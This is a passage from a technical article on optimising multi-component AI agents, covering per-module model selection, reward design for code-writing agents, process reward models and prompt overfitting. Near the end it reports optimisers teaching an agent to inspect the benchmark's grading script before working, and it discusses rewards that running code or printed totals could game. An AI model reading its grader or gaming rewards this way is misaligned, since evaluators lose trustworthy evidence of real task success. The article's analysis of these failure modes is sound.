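| Code generation | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems, and it used about as many full runs as DSPy and TextGrad. Some of the gaps are small. The product recommender's scores varied by two or three points between runs for most of the other methods.

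The learned rewards correctly predicted which of two outputs would lead to the better final result 78.0% of the time on average. GPT-4o, given 20 examples and asked to judge the same outputs, was right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Newer models may well judge better, but this is a good reason to test any optimiser that relies on a model to judge intermediate results.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the method reaches a point where no change to a single component improves the agent. A better agent may still exist, because an optimiser that changes one component at a time can miss two changes that help only when combined. This happened with one of the coding agents in the harness experiments.

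### Choosing a model for each module

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, leave the prompts alone and choose which model each module should use. If $f$ assigns a model to every module and $P(f)$ is the agent's average score, the goal is to maximise $P(f)$ over all assignments. Their method, LLMSelector, rests on three forms of monotonicity:

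- The agent's result never gets worse when one module does its job better.
- The ranking of models for a module doesn't depend on which models the other modules use.
- A better model in one module never makes another module do worse.

If all three hold, a developer can choose the best model for each module separately and get the best agent. Chen and colleagues say that the last two don't always hold in practice, and the earlier experiments with detectors and harnesses show how the first can fail too.

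LLMSelector takes the modules in turn. For each training question, it tries every model in the current module and asks another model, the diagnoser, how well the module did its job. The diagnoser sees the module's input and output and the correct final answer. LLMSelector keeps the best model for that question, then adopts the assignment that is most common across questions. It stops when a full pass changes nothing or the budget runs out. The score for a module can combine the diagnoser's verdict with the end-to-end result:

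$$p_j(f, z) = \hat{p}_j(f, z) + \gamma\, p(f, z)$$

Here $z$ is the question, $\hat{p}_j$ the diagnoser's score for module $j$, $p$ the end-to-end result and $\gamma$ its weight.

One test shows why the diagnoser is useful. The first module finds an entry in a table, and the second solves the sum it contains, such as "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?". The answer is 49, since a true comparison counts as 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the right entries but treated 10.9 as less than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro could do the sums but often picked the wrong entry. Claude scored 0% when used for both modules, and Gemini scored 30%. The agent scored 100% when Claude found the entry and Gemini solved it.

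A search that used only end-to-end scores got stuck with GPT-4o mini in both modules, because changing the model in either one alone didn't help. The run with two mistakes has the same problem, since neither fix works without the other. LLMSelector continued searching because its diagnoser detected that the first module had improved even though the final answer was still wrong.

Chen and colleagues report gains of 5 to 70 points over using the best single model throughout. The two largest gains come from artificial datasets like this one. On the other four datasets, the published scores imply gains of 5 to 9 points. The models date from 2024, and the best current ones probably have fewer weaknesses of this kind for a second model to make up for.

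The diagnoser's success is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's chance-level accuracy in the Optimas test. One difference is that the diagnoser has the correct answer. It is also easy to check a table lookup, while judging whether a table of totals includes every order requires the data.

### Reinforcement learning across tool calls

A developer who can change the weights can train the model on whole runs, tool calls included. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and each run $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. The training then computes each run's advantage over the group:

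$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update makes the text and code from runs with a positive advantage more likely, and those from runs with a negative advantage less likely. It only adjusts how likely the model is to write the same code again, so it needs no gradient from the interpreter.

The outcome of optimising the components together depends heavily on what earns a reward. *Visual-RFT++* (2026), which trains models to use tools on images, scores each turn separately and gives an accuracy reward of 1 to any turn that contains code. *TableMind++* (2026), an agent for questions about tables, gets its main reward for an exactly correct answer and an extra one for using tools well.

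### A reward for running code and a reward for right values

Take the file of four orders again, with 400 from North, 200 from South and 400 with no region. The model makes four attempts at plotting total revenue by region. Program A groups with the default settings and plots the result. Program B passes the raw orders to seaborn, which draws averages. Program D has a misspelled column name and crashes. Program C contains these lines:

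```python
totals = df.groupby("region", dropna=False)["revenue"].sum()
print(totals.sum(), df["revenue"].sum())
```

The first reward is 1 if the program runs. The second is 1 if the bars have the right heights.

| Program | Bars | Reward for running | Advantage | Reward for values | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400, 200 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B | 200, 200 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
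| C | 400, 200, 400 | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| D | None | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the first reward, training makes A, B and C more likely by the same amount. The model learns only to avoid misspelled columns. Once every program runs, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and learning stops with the silent errors still there.

With the second reward, only C becomes more likely. That includes its `print` line, which has no effect on the bars in this run. Over many tasks, the line earns its place. Suppose 30% of the training files have blank regions. A model that never checks gets 70% of the charts right. A model that prints both totals sees "600 1000" when rows are missing, and if it then repairs the code nine times out of ten, it gets

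$$0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.90 = 0.97$$

or 97% right. Under the first reward, both models score 100%, so there is no reason to learn the check.

To use the second reward, someone has to supply the right values for every training task. The training files also have to contain blank regions, because without them both models would score 100% again. Finally, the reward has to depend on the chart itself. If it depended on the printed totals, a program could print the right numbers, plot averages and still get full marks.

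*EviDARL* (2026) uses a reward close to the second one. One agent writes code that extracts evidence from several tables, and another answers the question from it. The first agent's reward is

$$R = I\,(0.20\,r_{\text{col}} + 0.70\,r_{\text{util}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{fmt}} - \text{penalties})$$

Here $I$ is 0 if the code crashes and 1 if it runs, $r_{\text{col}}$ rewards keeping the relevant columns, $r_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards the format, and $r_{\text{util}}$ is 1 if the second agent reaches the right answer. Running the code successfully adds no reward by itself. Tidy evidence with the right columns gets 0.30 if the final answer is wrong and 1.00 if it is right. However, GPT-5.5 decides which columns are relevant from the question and the first ten rows of each table, so this part of the reward, like any preview, can miss information that appears only in later rows.

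*CharTide* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces an existing chart. A second model answers questions about the image the code draws, and the share of correct answers is the main part of the reward. This ties the reward to what a reader would see, at least for the features the questions cover.

### Process rewards for data analysis

A reward at the end of a run doesn't identify which step deserved it, so process reward models score each step instead. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose process reward models perform badly on data analysis. They marked down harmless exploration, such as guessing a column name and getting an error, and they missed silent errors. In one case, an agent said it had drawn a risk zone on a map and saved the image. The code ran but the zone was missing, and the reward model still marked the step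 correct.

Their own model, DataPRM, can run code and query images before it scores a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0 for a mistake the run can't recover from and 0.5 for one the agent can correct. In training, the total reward for a run of $T$ steps is

$$r_{\text{total}} = (1 - \beta)\, r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

with $\beta = 0.5$, and the last step's score always matches the outcome. Consider a four-step run with a wrong filter at step 2. If DataPRM misses the error, the step scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the total is 0.375. If it catches the error, they might be 1, 0, 1 and 0, for a total of 0.25. A run that recovers from an early crash and gets the right answer scores 0.94.

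A small model trained this way scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two sets of data questions, and beat a version trained on outcomes alone. The results from choosing among finished runs are less impressive. When DataPRM picked the best of 16 attempts at each DABStep question, 40.9% of its picks were right, compared with 38.0% for a simple majority vote, a gain of 13 questions out of 450.

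*AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari et al., 2026) applies the same idea while the agent is working, without training it. A supervising model inspects the agent's files and runs checks. In one task, a wrong path made all 158,538 sound clips load as silence, and the supervisor detected that the predictions were identical. On 38 machine-learning competitions, the agent's average ranking rose from the 44.5th percentile to the 69.0th. Letting the agent keep its files between attempts accounted for 16.3 points of that gain, and the supervisor accounted for the other 8.2. The supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was a different model from the agent, so some of its contribution may simply come from a second model's help.

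### Overfitting

An optimiser tries many candidates and keeps the one that scores best, and the best score is partly luck. Suppose 20 prompts would each get half of all tasks right, and the optimiser tests them on 15 tasks. One prompt gets 11 or more right with probability 0.059. If the scores were independent, the chance that at least one prompt does so would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.059)^{20} \approx 0.70$$

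About 70% of the time, the winning prompt would appear to be at least 73% accurate. Real scores are less independent, since every prompt is tested on the same 15 tasks. Chen ran a search of the same size on competition maths. The chosen prompt for GPT-4.1 mini scored 80.0% on the validation tasks and 48.0% on the test.

On an instruction-following benchmark, the validation score was 96.7% and the test score was 51.5%. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so the validation tasks must have been easier than the test tasks or of a different kind. Bigger searches don't necessarily help. On a maths benchmark, tripling the search budget raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

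Prompts can also overfit by accumulating special cases. In *SAGE* (2026), an optimiser's prompt for one benchmark grew to about 12,000 tokens (word fragments) and did poorly on test tasks. On another benchmark, the same optimiser identified the underlying problem and produced the shortest prompt of the methods compared, at about 1,500 tokens.

### Optimising the same agent twice

Deployed agents get new kinds of tasks, so developers optimise them repeatedly. In July 2026, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi simulated this in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* with an agent that uses GPT-5.5 to do difficult command-line tasks. They compared three optimisers: GEPA; Meta Harness, which edits the harness code; and their own company's RELAI-VCL, which rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do.

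Each optimiser first had 200 rollouts to improve the agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then added 10 new tasks, tested the agents on all 22, and gave each optimiser another 200 rollouts. Every test ran each task twice. The table shows the published percentages as numbers of successful runs. The column for the new tasks is the second column minus the first.

| Agent | First 12 tasks (24 runs) | All 22 tasks (44 runs) | New tasks only (20 runs) | All 22 after second round (44 runs) |
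|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 24 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 30 | 14 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 32 | 13 | 34 |

GEPA's prompt helped slightly on the tasks it had trained on and seems to have hurt on new ones. The differences were small, with GEPA one run behind the original agent on all 22 tasks and three behind on the new ones. After the second round, which included the new tasks, GEPA did well again.

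The prompt is better evidence of overfitting. It grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and 195 in the second. Much of the added text is lessons about individual tasks, with their names, file paths and error messages. One lesson gives the exact folder where a particular web server should keep a file called `hello.html`. An agent doing a different job has to read that every time without benefiting from it. Twelve tasks are also very few to draw general rules from.

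Meta Harness made general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command had finished. On the new tasks alone, it did slightly better than RELAI-VCL. In the second round, every change it tried made the agent worse, and the final score was lower than the starting score. Keeping the earlier version would have avoided the drop.

Wang and colleagues attribute RELAI-VCL's lead to its rule against breaking solved tasks. The rule is sensible, and a developer could add it to any optimiser. But RELAI-VCL also searches over more parts of the agent than the other two optimisers, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the lead comes from the rule and how much from the wider search.

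### Which search steps matter

PRISM, an optimiser from Zhao and colleagues, changes both prompts and the code around tool calls. A model groups failed runs by cause and routes each group to the prompt, the tool code or both, depending on where a repair could work. PRISM can change the tool code in only three ways. The changed code can correct a malformed argument, return an error so that the model tries again, or block a call until an earlier step has happened.

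These patterns would suit the parts of a chart agent that developers can wrap in their own code but can't change. The harness could add `dropna=False` to a grouping call, reject a merge that lacks `validate`, or block a chart until the code has compared the totals with the file.

The researchers removed one part of PRISM at a time. The table shows the average gain in percentage points over the original agent on held-out tasks:

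| Removed from PRISM | Function calling | Retail service | Telecom service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.2 | 14.9 | 10.1 |
| Sending each failure to the right place | 5.3 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Limits on changes to tool code | 6.5 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Combining two candidates | 11.8 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Checking held-back tasks during the search | 10.7 | 12.9 | 1.4 |
| Record of earlier failures | 10.0 | 12.8 | −0.3 |

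Only the first two removals cut the gain by more than half on all three benchmarks. An optimiser did worse when given more freedom over the tool code, probably because a broad change can alter what a tool does in cases the search did not cover.

The telecom column is less reliable. The researchers scored the full version there differently from the others. The full version's final harness also contained no changes to tool code, yet it beat the prompt-only version by 3.3 points. That difference can only come from the search taking a different path or from chance, which shows how much these numbers vary.

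When limited to prompts, GEPA changed the three scores by +2.0, −4.7 and 0.0 points. These changes are far below its gains in Agrawal and colleagues' tests. Some failures in these benchmarks were malformed tool calls, which a prompt can't reliably prevent. With access to the tool code, GEPA raised the scores by 5.3, 1.4 and 4.4 points.

Results can also vary widely between searches. On the retail benchmark, an optimiser that always builds on its best result so far produced one agent that scored 23.0 points higher than the original and, with different training tasks, one that scored 13.5 points lower. A developer who runs only one search needs a separate set of tasks to check whether the agent improved.

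### When the end-to-end score is wrong

An optimiser improves whatever the score measures. In the Optimas tests, the score for multi-step questions compared the words of an answer with those of the correct one. If the correct answer is "Paris", then "Paris, France" scores 0.67 instead of 1 because of the extra word. Optimas learned to favour short answers and wrote a prompt that limited their length. Some of its gain therefore came from brevity, which users may not want.

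In a more worrying example from the repeated-optimisation test, one of GEPA's lessons begins "Always inspect '/tests/verify.sh' before configuring the system." That file is the program that grades the task. RELAI-VCL's changes also make the agent look for the grading program before it finishes. This habit would help on any task in the benchmark, so it may account for some of the improvement on new tasks, but it wouldn't help with work that has no grading program, such as a sales manager's spreadsheet.

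It would be an easy mistake to score charts only on appearance. Part of the reward in *MM-ReCoder* (2026) covers a chart's text, colours, type and layout, which is reasonable for its task of copying an existing chart. If a developer used only those four scores to train a data-analysis agent, the revenue chart with two equal bars could score very well. Training would then do nothing to correct the bars, and might improve only the chart's appearance.

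### Components that several agents share

So far the developer has had one agent and one score, but in a company the same file reader may serve a sales agent, a finance agent and a stock-keeping agent. Optimising it for the sales agent could break the others. For example, the search might make the reader drop rows with no customer because this improves the sales agent's score, but the finance agent may need those rows.

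In principle, a developer could maximise a weighted sum of all the agents' scores. But the number of test runs grows with every agent. Testing 20 versions of the reader on 100 tasks each takes 2,000 runs for one agent and 20,000 for ten. The best version of the reader could also change each time a team changed its agent.

This is the strongest argument for optimising a component separately, against a written contract. The reader's contract might require it to keep every row, report each column's unit and list any values it couldn't convert. Its developers can test whether it meets the contract without running any agent, and the other teams can rely on the contract. *CEPO* (2026) takes a similar approach within a single multi-agent system. It rewrites one agent's prompt using only that agent's inputs and outputs, and tells the optimiser to disregard later corrections.

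A change that improves the local score can still make some agent worse. A reasonable compromise is to search using the contract, then run each agent's end-to-end tests once on the winning version before release. With ten agents and 100 tasks each, that is 1,000 full runs instead of 20,000. No published experiment seems to have compared this with joint optimisation for a component that several agents really share.

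Some results suggest that separately optimised parts can still work in a new setting. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini itself. But PRISM's rules for tool calls were specific to each benchmark, and the retail rules would do nothing in the function-calling tests because the tools have different names. A shared component can safely learn what is true for every agent that uses it, such as how to read a date, but the definition of revenue probably belongs in each agent's own prompt.
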